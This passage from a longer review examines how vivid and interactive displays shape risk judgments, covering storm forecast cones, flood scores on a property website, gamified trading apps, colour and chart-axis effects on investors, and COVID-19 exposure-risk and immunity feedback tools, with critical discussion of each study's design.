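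The separate tracks caused a different error. In a second experiment, 43 students chose which of two oil rigs would suffer more damage. They picked the rig farther from the centre of the forecast in 12 of 688 trials when a track ran through the nearer rig, and in 304 of 688 when a track ran through the farther one. The tracks are only a sample of the routes a storm might take, so a rig between two lines is no safer than a rig on one of them.

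Blurring the edge of the storm forecast cone does not seem to help people read it as experts do. In *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation*, Millet, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) gave 43 students the official cone and two redesigns with blurred edges and written explanations, one of which also used graded shading. The students distributed chips worth 100 points among eight compass directions to show where they thought the storm would go. Neither redesign brought their answers closer to those of three meteorologists, though a sample of this size could have missed a modest improvement. Animation may have more effect. In *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*, Witt and Clegg (2021) found that animated ensembles implied a larger area at risk than the cone did.

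### Flood scores on a property website

Ratings of concern and guesses about imaginary oil rigs do not show what people would do with money at stake. Redfin, an American property website and estate agency, ran a much larger test on people looking for homes. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) reports that Redfin randomly assigned 17.5 million users to see or not see a flood section on each property's page between October 2020 and January 2021. The section scored the home's flood risk from 1 (minimal) to 10 (extreme), on a colour scale from light green to dark red. Users could open it to read the chance of flooding over periods of up to 30 years. It sat about two-thirds of the way down the page, Redfin did not advertise it, and users could not filter their searches by it.

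Among registered users who had been looking at homes with high flood risk, those who could see the scores were viewing homes with 12% less risk after two months. When they made offers, the homes had flood scores about 57% lower than in the control group. The scores had little effect on the searches of people who were already looking at safer homes. This pattern is closer to the sorting map in the county example than to the shifting one, because behaviour changed mainly where the danger was high. Users from Republican and Democratic counties responded similarly, unlike the South Floridians who saw flood maps.

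Redfin's *Homebuyers With Access to Flood Risk Data Bid on Lower Risk Homes* reports that the effect of showing flood risk scores grew over time. Among users who had been viewing homes at extreme risk, those shown the scores viewed homes with 7% less risk than the control group did in the first week, and 25% less after nine weeks or more. This growth makes it unlikely that users were only reacting to a colourful new feature. Fairweather and colleagues think users gradually learned which areas to avoid. The response was also strongest for homes that federal flood maps had not marked as dangerous, where the score gave users new information.

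The effect on prices is less certain. The researchers compared homes whose Redfin viewers could all see the scores with homes whose viewers could not, and estimate that high-risk homes sold for about $7,000 (1.7%) less when viewers had the scores. Those viewers made up only about 8% of the market, so the researchers multiplied the effect by roughly twelve and suggested that prices of high-risk homes would fall by 21% if every buyer had the scores. This assumes that each additional informed buyer lowers the price by the same amount, but a few uninformed bidders might be enough to keep a price up.

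Redfin and several rival sites later showed flood scores to everyone, so a fall that large ought to be noticeable in flood-prone places. But in an interview published by Brookings (2026), Daryl Fairweather, Redfin's chief economist, said it was hard to see climate risk in house prices except at a very local level. Only about 4% of American homes are high-risk, so regional averages could hide a real effect. Selective reporting is also possible. Metcalfe (2024) registered the trial, in an entry also called *Expecting Climate Change*, more than three years after it ended, so outsiders cannot check the results against a plan written in advance.

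The researchers did not measure what users believed, and the scores come from a computer model that overstates the risk of some homes and understates that of others. Redfin showed the scores without a margin of error. Matthew Kahn, one of the researchers, argues in an article from USC Dornsife that buyers are still better off with imperfect data, partly because sellers then have a reason to protect their homes. His argument is persuasive if the errors are modest and random, but an owner whose safe house gets a score of 9 will disagree.

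Ownership may partly explain why buyers changed their behaviour while many coastal residents became less worried. Fairweather and colleagues cite a 2024 survey experiment by Conell-Price and Mulder, in which homeowners who had underestimated their flood risk did not revise their beliefs after learning the same flood model's estimate. Someone choosing between two houses can easily avoid the risk, but an owner may have to accept a loss. The time periods also differed, as Redfin's scores covered the length of a mortgage and the sea-level maps extended to 2100.

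### Naming the suburb

None of these studies varied only whether a display mentioned the viewer's own location. Nurit Nobel and Michael Hiscox came closer, using emails instead of maps. With a large Australian bank, they emailed wildfire preparation advice to nearly 13,000 homeowners in fire-prone areas. Some emails named the recipient's suburb and others were generic. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *When climate risk hits home, people listen*, published in December 2025, people who received the local version were twice as likely to seek more information about protecting their homes.

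The number of people who responded was still modest. If 1% of recipients ordinarily looked for more information, doubling the rate would add one person in every hundred. That could be worthwhile for a bank with a million customers, since naming a suburb costs almost nothing. But the experiment measured interest in advice, and homeowners who read about precautions such as clearing gutters may not take them. It also did not test whether the local emails made people's estimates of their fire risk more accurate.

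The advice in the emails may explain why naming a place helped in this study when marking an address on a flood map did not. The emails listed inexpensive steps to take before the fire season, such as clearing flammable material from around the house, while the map only showed how far the sea might reach by 2100. Nobel and Hiscox call for tests with other hazards and in other countries, and a flood map with a short list of practical steps would be an obvious one to try.

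## What do vivid displays do to financial risk-taking?

The house-hunters on Redfin's website had real money at stake, unlike most people in the experiments on epidemics and climate. Investing offers many more tests of that kind. Brokers record every trade, so researchers can see what investors do after viewing a display and what it costs them. Researchers who simulate a market set the odds, so they can also work out which choices are mistakes.

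The feeling is often different too. A red infection map might frighten people into caution, but falling confetti in a trading app is meant to be fun, and people who are enjoying themselves may take more risk. Regulators worry about this partly because many users of these apps are young and new to investing. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024), a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reports that four firms opened 1.15 million British accounts in the first four months of 2021. The main concern is frequent trading, which tends to lower returns through fees and habits such as selling winning shares while keeping losing ones.

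Even so, a loss does not prove that a decision was bad, because luck dominates short-term results. Taking more risk can also be a reasonable preference, just as paying extra for wildfire protection can be.

### Confetti and badges

Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican tested game-like trading features in a randomised online experiment (*Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior*, *Management Science*). Confetti and achievement badges raised trading volume by 5.17% on average. But these features caused only about 30% of the difference in trading between gamified and plain platforms. The other 70% came from differences between the people who chose each platform. Those who preferred confetti and badges tended to know less about finance and to trade more erratically.

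If the two figures use the same measure, people on gamified platforms traded about 17% more than people on plain ones. Comparing the two groups without random assignment would then have made the effect of the confetti look more than three times its actual size.

An earlier experiment by the same three researchers, with 605 people, measured risk-taking rather than how much people traded. *Gamification and Copy Trading in Finance* (Broihanne, 2023) describes its design. In each round, participants held an asset whose price either rose or crashed to zero every two seconds, and they could sell at any time, so holding on for longer meant taking more risk. Confetti, badges and encouraging messages increased risk-taking, especially in volatile markets and among people with little financial knowledge. However, the badges rewarded time spent on the platform, so they may have encouraged people to hold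 on even if they didn't feel excited.

Broihanne tested confetti and badges separately in an experiment for the French financial regulator. She gave 366 students in Strasbourg €22 each to invest over 16 rounds. In each round, they split their money between a risky asset, which was equally likely to gain 6% or lose 4%, and a safe account that earned nothing. After the fourth round, one group began to see confetti and messages such as "Well done!". Other groups won badges, with no cash value, for the wealth in either their risky account or their safe one. Some of these groups also learned how many badges everyone else had won. The last group could copy the most successful participant.

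| Group | Average share in the risky asset, rounds 1–4 | Rounds 5–16 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added features | 49.6% | 47.5% | −2.1 |
| Confetti and praise | 57.3% | 58.1% | +0.8 |
| Private badges for the risky account | 52.6% | 54.0% | +1.4 |
| Badges for the risky account, with others' badges shown | 52.5% | 55.6% | +3.0 |
| Private badges for the safe account | 51.5% | 47.4% | −4.1 |
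| Badges for the safe account, with others' badges shown | 53.9% | 51.1% | −2.8 |
| Option to copy the best performer | 56.1% | 66.1% | +10.0 |

Broihanne concludes that badges nudge people toward more or less risk, depending on which the badges reward, and that confetti has no effect. The confetti group took more risk than the control group, but it had already done so before any confetti appeared.

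The contrast between badges and confetti is weaker when the groups are compared with the control group, which cut its risky share by 2.1 points over the session. Relative to the control group, the risky share rose by 2.9 points with confetti and 3.5 points with private badges for risk, while badges for safety lowered it by only 2.0 and 0.7 points. With about 50 students in each group, differences this small cannot show that badges work and confetti doesn't.

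The option to copy had a much larger effect, although only about one in five people used it. Those who didn't copy also took more risk than the control group. The asset's gains were random, so the best performer over four rounds was probably someone who had invested heavily and been lucky. Presenting that person as an example makes heavy investment look like skill. But the extra risk wasn't necessarily an error in this market, because the asset gained 1% a round on average. Investing another ten percentage points of one's money over the last 12 rounds would have added about 26 cents to expected earnings.

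### Points, feeds and flashing prices

The Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, found that some trading app features led people to trade more in promoted stocks. Its investor website, GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca, describes an experiment in which people traded six fictitious stocks with $10,000 of virtual money. People who saw a social feed with posts promoting certain stocks traded 12% more in those stocks. People who could copy a "high performing" user traded 18% more in the promoted stocks. A leaderboard and a table of other users' trades had no significant effect.

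In the commission's earlier trial, which involved 2,430 people according to GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca, participants who earned points of negligible value for trading made 39% more trades. Participants shown a list of the most-traded stocks were 14% more likely to trade those stocks, but did not trade more often overall. Neither feature is especially vivid, since the points were a small reward for trading and the list drew attention to particular stocks.

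The British trial gives the best measure of what such features cost. Gathergood and colleagues gave 9,140 people 10,000 experimental pounds each, worth 50p in real money, to spread over nine invented shares and funds. For the next five minutes, participants could trade for a 2% fee or switch screens and earn a penny for each short code they typed correctly. Prices rose by an average of 4% a minute but were otherwise unpredictable, so the best strategy was to invest everything at the start and then type codes instead of trading.

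| Feature added to the app | What people saw | Effect on number of trades |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing prices | Red and green flickers, with arrows, as prices changed | Not significant |
| Notifications | A message about a price move every 15 seconds | +11% |
| Leaderboard | The top traders' returns and the person's own place | Not significant |
| Points and prize draw | Points for buying, which improved the chance of winning £10 | +12% |

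People using the plain app made 13.6 trades on average, and the two features that increased trading each added about one and a half. No feature made final portfolios riskier overall, although notifications and the prize draw slightly raised the share of trades in the riskiest investments. Among people aged 18 to 34, every feature except flashing prices led to a riskier final portfolio. That result comes from one of many subgroup comparisons, so it needs to be replicated.

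Returns did not differ between the groups either, but the trial could hardly have detected a difference. Each extra trade lowered a person's return by about 0.1 percentage points, so 1.6 extra trades would lower it by about 0.16 points. Individual returns had a standard deviation of 28.6 points, so with roughly 1,800 people in each group, only a gap of about 2 points or more would be statistically significant.

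All four features also led people to type fewer codes, by 1.1 to 3.8 out of an average of 15.1, which cost them between 1p and 4p. The extra trades would have cost less than a tenth of a penny, so most of the harm in this experiment came from distraction. Flashing prices distracted people without making them trade more, and people who saw the flashes also opened the information on risk and past performance about 10% less often.

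### Red for losses

Brokers often show losses in red, which could make investors feel them more strongly. Bazley, Cronqvist and Mormann (2017), in *Visual Finance*, compared red with other colours for the same financial data. They ran eight experiments with a total of 1,451 people, according to Niccum (2021), in *The color red influences investor behavior, financial research reveals*. These are among the few experiments on risk displays that change a colour but keep the numbers the same.

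In *It's the Little Things That Can Color an Investor's Outlook*, a column first published in *The Wall Street Journal*, Zweig gives an example of the choices. Both gambles had a 70% chance of a win and a 30% chance of a loss. One would win $2 or lose $1.50, and the other would win $4 or lose $5. The second is riskier but worth more on average ($1.30 versus 95 cents). Showing the losses in red instead of black made people about 25% more risk-averse. Across different tasks, red reduced risk-taking by 15% to 30%, according to *Visual Finance 101* (2020), an article from Mormann's university, SMU.

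Red also affected forecasts. When people predicted the next six months from charts of falling share prices, those who saw red charts expected the fall to continue, while those who saw black or blue ones expected a rebound. Yellow and blue did not have the same effects as red. Red had no effect on colour-blind people and a weaker one in China, where it stands for prosperity. The Chinese result suggests that much of the effect comes from learned associations with the colour.

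These results don't show that red makes people judge worse. Turning down the larger gamble means giving up 35 cents on average to avoid the risk of a bigger loss, which is reasonable. A falling share may keep falling or recover, so the people who saw black charts had no better reason for optimism than the others had for pessimism.

One experiment even suggests that red can help. In *Does the Color of Feedback Affect Investment Decisions?*, investors repeatedly divided their money between a stock fund and a bond fund and received coloured feedback on the results. The colour did not change how much they put in each fund, but red feedback made them less likely to chase past returns by moving money into whatever had just done well. The unchanged split conflicts with the finding that red generally makes people avoid risk, so red's effect on risk-taking probably depends on the task.

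Betterment, an American automated investment service, has changed its design for this reason. Zweig reports that it stopped colour-coding short-term price changes and began showing a muted red only to investors who were falling short of their long-term goals and so might need to act.

### Stretched axes and price lines

A chart can make an investment look riskier even without colour. In *Scale matters*, Huber and Huber (2018) showed 193 students in Innsbruck ten years of invented results for a series of assets. In one version, the vertical axis fitted the data closely, so the ups and downs filled the chart. In the other, the axis covered three times the range, so the same ups and downs were a third as tall. The instructions warned students that the axis might change.

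Students still rated most assets as riskier when the axis fitted closely. The exception was assets with steady gains, which few people considered risky on either axis. The axis did not affect the returns they expected.

The students did not seem to use "risk" to mean volatility, the size of an asset's ups and downs, as finance textbooks usually do. They gave similar risk ratings to two assets that lost about 3% a year, although one was six times as volatile as the other. This is not obviously a mistake, because few savers would call an asset safe if it reliably lost money, even though it would not be volatile.

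European Union rules required funds to show their past returns as bars, on an axis that does not compress them. Suppose one fund's returns vary by about one percentage point around their average and another's vary by six. If each chart's axis is fitted closely to its own fund's returns, the two funds look equally unsteady. On a shared axis, the second fund's swings are six times as tall. Huber and Huber recommend a constant axis for this reason. In the terms of the county example, the close-fitting axis produces an overall shift in perceived risk, while the shared axis helps people discriminate between a safer fund and a riskier one. The shared axis also makes the safer fund's own history harder to read.

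The type of chart affects forecasts even when the axis stays the same. Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2016), in *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets*, showed about 350 students in Mannheim a year of monthly data for artificial assets, either as a line of prices or as bars of monthly returns. Students who saw bars forecast returns 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points a month lower. The assets gained or lost an average of 1.4% a month, so the effect of the chart was about as large as the difference between a growing asset and a flat one. The effect persisted even though the most accurate forecasters were paid €21 and everyone else €6.

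The bars did improve one part of the students' reasoning. Students who saw price lines extrapolated only from the most recent months, whereas those who forecast returns from bars used the whole year. The researchers had drawn every month at random around a fixed trend, so each month was equally informative and it was better to use them all. HKUST (2015), the business school of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, similarly reports that in five studies of price charts, some with eye-tracking, the last trading days had far too much influence on people's investment decisions.

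### Notifications and lists in real accounts

Price alerts interrupt people at particular moments. In the experiment by Chapkovski and colleagues, an asset's price changed every five seconds, and participants got an alert when it had moved in the same direction three times in a row. If rises and falls are equally likely, such runs don't help predict the next move, and chance alone would produce roughly 9 to 15 of them in a five-minute round, depending on whether overlapping runs count. Some participants sensibly ignored the alerts. Others expected the price to reverse, so they sold after rises and bought after falls. The alerts helped participants with accurate beliefs learn, but reinforced the trading mistakes of those with inaccurate beliefs.

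Studies of real accounts also link alerts to riskier trading. Gathergood and colleagues describe a 2022 paper by Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam, who analysed records from a large broker that messaged customers about big price changes and company earnings dates. Customers who received the messages traded with more leverage, or borrowed money, which magnifies both gains and losses. The effect was largest among younger, male and less experienced customers. Gathergood and colleagues also cite Moss (2022), who found that alerts about price moves of 5% in either direction raised trading by customers of the American app Robinhood by 25% immediately afterwards.

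A big price move can prompt trading even without an alert. A fixed alert threshold helps researchers isolate the alert's effect, because a share that has risen 4.9% is in nearly the same position as one that has risen 5.1%, but only the second triggers a message.

Robinhood's lists of the shares with the largest price changes over the previous day are a purer case of directing attention. In a 2022 study, Brad Barber and colleagues found that these lists drew the app's users into trading the listed shares, and that the users earned poorer returns as a result. This is probably because thousands of people see the same short list and buy the same shares, which pushes prices up, and later buyers lose money when prices fall back.

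Comparisons between whole apps are harder to interpret. In *Playing the market* (2025), Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues sorted British trading apps by their number of engagement features. The data covered more than 176,000 accounts, according to Investment News NZ. The median user of an app with five or more features made seven times as many trades as the median user of an app with one or none. Losses above 2% of a person's income for the period were 4.8 percentage points more common on the feature-heavy apps, after adjustment for age, sex and income.

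Nearly all the difference in returns came from cryptocurrencies and contracts for difference (bets on an asset's price movement without owning the asset), which only the feature-heavy apps in the sample offered. The data are from November 2021 to November 2022, when cryptocurrency prices fell steeply, so returns on the same apps might have been much better in a rising market. The features may still have done harm if they drew people towards these products, but the study can't test that.

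Changes within apps offer a better comparison. LeCompte, in *Stock Trading as a Game*, summarises a 2024 paper on 1,419 updates to the apps of 17 American brokers between 2018 and 2021. Cumulative returns to small investors were 28% lower after updates that added game-like features than after updates that fixed bugs, and the returns were more volatile. But brokers may have added such features when the market was already excitable, so timing could explain some of the difference.

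### Emotion or attention?

Attention explains more of the change in trading than excitement does. In the British trial, alerts and prize points increased trading, while flashing colours did not. Confetti and badges together increased trading by about 5% in one experiment, and confetti alone had no clear effect in another. Lists and social feeds steered people towards particular shares without any celebratory effects. The two explanations overlap, since an alert about a 5% gain may excite people as well as interrupt them. Most of these researchers recorded trades rather than feelings.

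Red is the main exception, because it made people more cautious. Blue and yellow also stand out from black but didn't have this effect, so visual prominence alone can't explain it. The meaning people attach to red probably matters. A vivid financial display can therefore push people towards risk or away from it, depending on what it draws attention to and what its features mean to the viewer.

No feature clearly improved investors' returns. In Broihanne's experiment, badges for the risky account would have raised average earnings slightly, but only because the odds favoured risk. The same badges would lose people money in a market with bad odds. Apart from simulated investment outcomes, which let people sample possible results, the best evidence of better judgment comes from fairly plain design choices, such as using the same axis for every fund or showing returns as bars. Gathergood and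 colleagues suggest that apps could use attention-grabbing features to direct people to fees and risk information, but none of the four features they tested made people consult that information more.

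## When do interactive displays make risk judgments more accurate?

In an interactive display with accuracy feedback, viewers guess a risk and then see the benchmark and the size of their error. They get the risk information without having to look it up, and researchers get numerical estimates they can score.

### Imagine, guess, check

Psychologists at Duke University tested such a procedure on Americans' judgments of COVID-19 risk in *Pairing facts with imagined consequences improves pandemic-related risk perception* (Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues, 2021). They first surveyed 303 people, whose sense of local risk was probably inaccurate but predicted how closely they followed public health guidance. This gave the researchers a reason to correct it. They then took 735 other people through five steps.

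1. Everyone rated how risky 15 everyday activities were, such as shopping for groceries or eating in a restaurant.
2. Three-quarters of them imagined a story about illness.
3. Everyone guessed the chance, from 0% to 100%, that at least one person would be infected in local groups of various sizes, from 5 people to 500.
4. The researchers showed them the chance calculated from current case numbers in their own county, and whether they had guessed too high or too low.
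5. Everyone rated the activities again immediately, and once more between one and three weeks later.

Bates reports in *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* that people who had overestimated the local risk came to see 12 of the 15 activities as safer. People who had underestimated it became more wary, though apparently not of grocery shopping. An overall shift in perceived risk cannot explain this pattern, because it would move both groups in the same direction. The changes were larger for people who were more surprised by the true figure, and they persisted at the later follow-up.

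The activity ratings have no correct value, so they show that people moved in the right direction but not how close to the truth they ended up. Everyone also received the feedback, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, so some of the movement in both directions might have happened without the feedback.

### What imagination adds to feedback

In the second step, one quarter of the participants imagined giving a dinner for friends and relatives, whom they named. In the story, a guest coughs at the table and tests positive three days later, so the host has to call everyone else and tell them to get tested. Another quarter imagined the same events happening to a stranger. The third group imagined a family of rabbits feeling ill after eating spoiled vegetables, and the last group imagined nothing.

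Imagining a COVID-19 scene first made people learn more from a surprising figure. The group that pictured its own friends and family had the most lasting change in attitudes. So a vivid scene seems to have strengthened the effect of the feedback, at least for a few weeks. But every group that imagined the scene then saw the figures, so the experiment cannot show what effect the scene would have had alone.

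In a study of 546 people aged 18 to 81, those over 60 who had imagined their own dinner party rated everyday activities as riskier one to three weeks later than other people over 60 did. They also said they had read more about local risk, but their risk estimates were no more accurate. In *Risks, real and imagined*, a commentary on the study, Bulley and Schacter point out that these participants may simply have become more averse to risk, whatever the real danger. If the exercise works by making people anxious in general, it could also deepen loneliness or increase hesitancy about vaccines.

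Experiments in which people imagine outcomes without getting feedback support that worry. In one described in *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception*, 105 volunteers read about five risky situations, such as ignoring persistent medical problems. Some wrote down three bad consequences of each, while others did sums. In research of this kind, people with more vivid negative images gave higher estimates of risk, apparently because the images were stressful, according to Sobkow and colleagues. Bulley and Schacter also cite an experiment in which imagining a pleasant trip made catching COVID-19 seem less likely.

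Whether imagining a scene raises or lowers people's risk estimates therefore depends on the scene. Imagining a frightening dinner party would raise the estimates of someone who already overestimated the risk, and imagining a pleasant holiday would lower the estimates of someone who already underestimated it. Feedback depends on the gap between a person's guess and the evidence, so it can correct both errors.

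### The chance that someone in a crowd is infected

The benchmark in step four is exposure risk, the chance that at least one person in a group is infected. It is calculated the same way as the 34% for the ten Thanksgiving diners. If a share p of local people are infected, the risk for a group of n people is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When 1% of people are infected, the risk is about 18% for 20 people in a coffee shop and about 63% for 100 people in a cinema.

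| Setting | People | If 0.5% are infected | If 1% are infected | If 2% are infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee shop | 20 | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| Grocery store | 50 | 22% | 39% | 64% |
| Cinema | 100 | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| Graduation ceremony | 1,000 | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A crowd five times as large is less than five times as risky, because the chance that someone in it is infected cannot exceed 100%. The formula can also be used to find the infection rate that a person's guess implies. In Bulley and Schacter's example, someone guesses 19% for a group of 25 when the true figure is 33%. That person is in effect assuming that about 0.8% of local people are infected, when the real share is about 1.6%.

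The formula assumes that infected people are as likely as anyone else to turn up and are spread at random through the population. Many sick people stay at home, which lowers the risk. Exposure also doesn't always lead to infection, since an infected person in the back row of a cinema may not infect anyone in the front row. Someone who mistakenly estimated the chance of infection instead of exposure would give a much lower figure than the benchmark, and the researchers would score it as an underestimate.

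### The event-risk website

The Duke group and colleagues at Georgia Tech added the guessing game to a public website that had been showing exposure risk since July 2020. Visitors saw a map of American counties coloured by risk and could choose an event size from 10 to 5,000 people. A panel beside the map compared the chosen size to familiar places, such as a supermarket. In a separate quiz, visitors made guesses about the four settings in the table, then saw each guess next to the website's estimate.

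*Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* analysed answers from 11,169 users between September 2021 and January 2022. Among the 4,841 who took the quiz, guesses were only 2.5 points too low on average, but individuals missed widely in both directions. Users overestimated the risk for groups of 20 people and underestimated it for groups of 100 and 1,000. They also guessed too high when the virus was rare in their county and too low when it was common. Like the residents in the county example before they saw a map, they judged the average risk fairly well but were poor at telling larger risks from smaller ones.

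In a group of 1,000 people, the true chance that at least one is infected is usually so close to 100% that nobody can overestimate it by much. The researchers therefore checked 501 cases in which the chance was 90% or lower, which happens when fewer than about 0.23% of people are infected. Users still guessed 8.4 percentage points too low.

The quiz's sliders may explain some of these errors. Each slider started at 50%, and 16% of users submitted 50% for every question. The researchers excluded those quizzes, but other users may have moved the sliders too little. If 1% of people are infected, anyone who stays too close to 50% will guess too high for the coffee shop and too low for the cinema and the graduation, which is the pattern the researchers found. Lichtenstein and colleagues similarly found that the starting figure they gave people changed their estimates of deaths.

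After viewing the map, users said whether they were more or less willing to attend an event of the chosen size. Willingness fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale (d = −0.39). The fall was larger for bigger events, except at 5,000 people, perhaps because few users would have attended an event that large anyway. Willingness fell by a similar amount after the quiz (d = −0.38).

The average hides differences between quiz-takers who had guessed differently. The researchers sorted them by whether their average error was within 10 points of zero.

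| Quiz-takers | Number who rated willingness | Average change in willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed too low | 751 | −0.51 |
| Guessed about right | 874 | −0.28 |
| Guessed too high | 593 | −0.01 |

Scores fell by 0.28 points among people who had guessed about right, even though the quiz had little to correct, which looks like an overall shift towards caution. The changes in the other groups differed from this by about a quarter of a point in opposite directions, which looks like the effect of the feedback. The two effects cancelled out for people who had guessed too high, so learning that they had exaggerated the danger did not make them more willing to go out, although such people did relax in the earlier experiment.

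This split is only approximate because the averages could hide large errors. Someone who guessed 25 points too high for the coffee shop and 25 too low for the cinema could count as accurate. But the split shows why the average fall in willingness is a poor measure of success, since the map lowered willingness just as much without giving any feedback on guesses.

The website also had no control group. Its d values compare people's answers with no change, rather than with the answers of people who saw a plain display, so they are not comparable to effect sizes from randomised experiments. The researchers took a single rating, after viewing, and did not measure whether people later avoided crowds. Even anonymous users may have felt that "less willing" was the responsible answer. The analysis used only each person's first quiz, so it shows how wrong people were before the feedback but not whether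 they became more accurate afterwards.

The users were also unusual. About 170,000 people visited the site in those months, and roughly one in fifteen both used the tools and agreed to share their answers. Of the 612 of them who answered an optional survey, 71% were politically liberal and 67% were women. Quiz-takers from Republican-leaning counties were about as accurate as others, but feedback changed their willingness less. In a related study that recruited a broader audience through social media ads, the tools worked for both liberals and conservatives.

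The benchmark was an estimate. The website multiplied reported cases by four to allow for untested infections. If the right multiplier in some county was two, the infected share there would be half what the site assumed. A user who guessed 39% for the cinema could then be exactly right while the site gave the true figure as 63%. Because accuracy feedback moves people towards whatever figure it presents, an inaccurate benchmark would move them away from the truth.

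People also usually accept good news about their own risks more readily than bad news, so feedback would correct overestimates more than underestimates. In *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, 58 people tested outside the pandemic showed this bias when revising their estimates of bad events in their own lives. Among 65 people tested during it, the bias faded. On the website, bad news had a larger effect than good news, although the general move towards caution alone could have produced that result.

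### Feedback about immunity

Protection against COVID-19 weakens with time, so people whose last vaccine or infection was long ago may be at more risk than they think. In a later experiment, reported in *Personalized feedback about immunity corrects risk misestimation and motivates vaccination*, Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 882 participants an estimate of their own protection, based on when they had been infected or vaccinated. Others saw an existing flyer from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention about the updated vaccines.

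The personal feedback brought perceived risk closer to the estimates (d = 0.35), while the flyer had no effect (d = −0.03). The changes in belief persisted two months later, and the researchers found similar results among another 553 people who used the tool on a public website. The feedback worked especially well for older adults, who are most likely to become severely ill.

The flyer was a weak comparison, however, because it lacked the information that the feedback supplied. *Personalized Feedback about COVID-19 Immunity Corrects Risk Misestimation and Motivates Booster Vaccinations* (Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a third group that saw the same flyer with facts about fading immunity added. The added facts improved beliefs modestly overall, though not among older adults. More people in this group and in the feedback group later reported getting a booster than in the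 group that saw the original flyer. Part of the benefit therefore came from telling people that immunity fades, which any leaflet could do.

The researchers also report that uptake was 2 to 14 times the national rate over the same period. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because people who volunteer for a COVID-19 survey and answer it again two months later are probably more interested in vaccination than most Americans.

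Personal details do not help everyone equally. *An Online Application to Explain Community Immunity with Personalized Avatars* reports a randomised trial in which the application raised perceived risk and improved vaccination intentions on average. The benefits were larger for people with a collectivist outlook, and the effects were sometimes negative for individualists. The immunity feedback concerned only the user's own protection, which may be why it did not need to appeal to the group.

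### Interactive news graphics

News stories often pair a statistic with one person's experience, and readers can give that experience too much weight. Suppose a drought ruins the crops of one farmer in ten, and an article interviews two farmers who both lost everything. Readers may conclude that most farmers lost their crops, even if the article prints the correct figure. Communication researchers call the people in such stories exemplars, and the figure for the whole group a base rate.

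*Vivid and Engaging* (2024), an experiment published in *Digital Journalism*, tested whether interactivity could weaken this pull by presenting base rates on climate change and same-sex marriage as text, a static chart or an interactive graphic. Readers processed the base rates more systematically in the interactive version, and those who did so had a more accurate view of the issue. The researchers think the graphic worked partly because it seemed more vivid and held readers' attention.

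Here vividness probably helped because the vivid part was the base rate. In a typical article, the photograph and quotation are more vivid than the number. The same principle explains Smith and Shaffer's finding that it matters whether a picture fits a leaflet's argument. The evidence for accuracy is indirect, though, because the researchers could vary the graphic but not how carefully each person read it, and careful readers might have answered more accurately with any format.

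Interactivity can also distract. In a different experiment, the economists Abel, Byker and Carpenter asked people to estimate death rates from COVID-19 while tracking a cartoon virus that jumped around a grid every two seconds, with a small bonus for remembering where it had been. These people gave higher estimates for every age group than people without the tracking task did. A display that keeps viewers busy with moving parts might have the same effect, even if nothing in it is frightening.

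### Letting people sample the outcomes

Some displays let people experience a probability instead of reading it. A user clicks to draw one possible result at a time, such as a year's return on a fund, and watches the results build up. In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays*, Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) described a risky and a risk-free investment to people using numbers, sampling, a graph, or a "risk tool" that combined these formats. Readers can try all four in an online companion to *Experiences and descriptions of financial uncertainty* (Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig, 2019).

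People who used the risk tool put more money into the risky fund. As in Broihanne's experiment with badges, that alone would not show better judgment, but they also recalled the fund's expected return and chance of a loss more accurately. The difference in risk-taking may not last. Investors who had only read a description held similar amounts of the risky asset after investing for several periods, presumably because they had by then seen real outcomes.

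Sampling leads to accurate judgments only if people draw enough outcomes, and the exposure formula shows how many they need. If a fund crashes in one year out of 20 on average, someone who draws ten years has a 60% chance of never seeing a crash (0.95^10) and may conclude that the fund is safe. After 100 draws, the chance of missing it is below 1%. For a crash that happens one year in 100, even 100 draws leave a 37% chance of missing it. A graph of all the possible outcomes, like the one in the risk tool, solves this problem.

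Vaccines are a harder case, because people must weigh two sets of small risks. In 2023, Odette Wegwarth and colleagues tested an interactive simulation on 1,255 unvaccinated and hesitant German adults, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Covid-19*. The German science news service idw reports that 651 people read the risks as text and 604 saw the simulation. Both formats gave the chances of infection, hospital admission, intensive care and death among 100,000 vaccinated and 100,000 unvaccinated people of the participant's age, along with the possible side effects.

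The simulation shifted intentions towards vaccination more than the text did. Both gave the same information, so the format must explain the difference. This makes the comparison cleaner than the one between immunity feedback and a flyer. But the researchers measured intentions and how people weighed the benefits against the harms, and did not score anyone's estimates for accuracy. AJMC's *Vaccine hesitancy abated with interactive risk ratio simulation* notes that they also did not ask participants why they had changed their minds. Participants may have understood the figures better, or may just have found the simulation more convincing.

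That choice of outcome is common. A 2025 review, *Interactive, Narrative-Based Digital Health Interventions for Vaccine Communication*, covered 25 interactive, story-based vaccine tools, 12 of which had been tested for their effect on people's intention to get vaccinated. Most of those tests had positive results, which shows that the tools can persuade people but not how well they inform them.

### When a correction has side effects

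Correcting people who overestimate a danger may also remove one of their reasons to protect others. Abel, Byker and Carpenter (2020), in *Socially Optimal Mistakes?*, asked 928 Americans in March 2020 how many of 1,000 people of various ages infected with COVID-19 would die. Participants, who were 37 on average, greatly overestimated the death rate for people their own age, but the typical participant put the rate for people over 70 at less than half the actual figure.

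Some participants then saw the true death rate for their own age group next to their guess. Others also saw the rate for older people. Afterwards, participants could watch a 36-second video about protecting themselves and a video of almost two and a half minutes about protecting older people. They could also donate part of a 50-cent bonus to pandemic relief. The researchers recorded how long people watched, without telling them.

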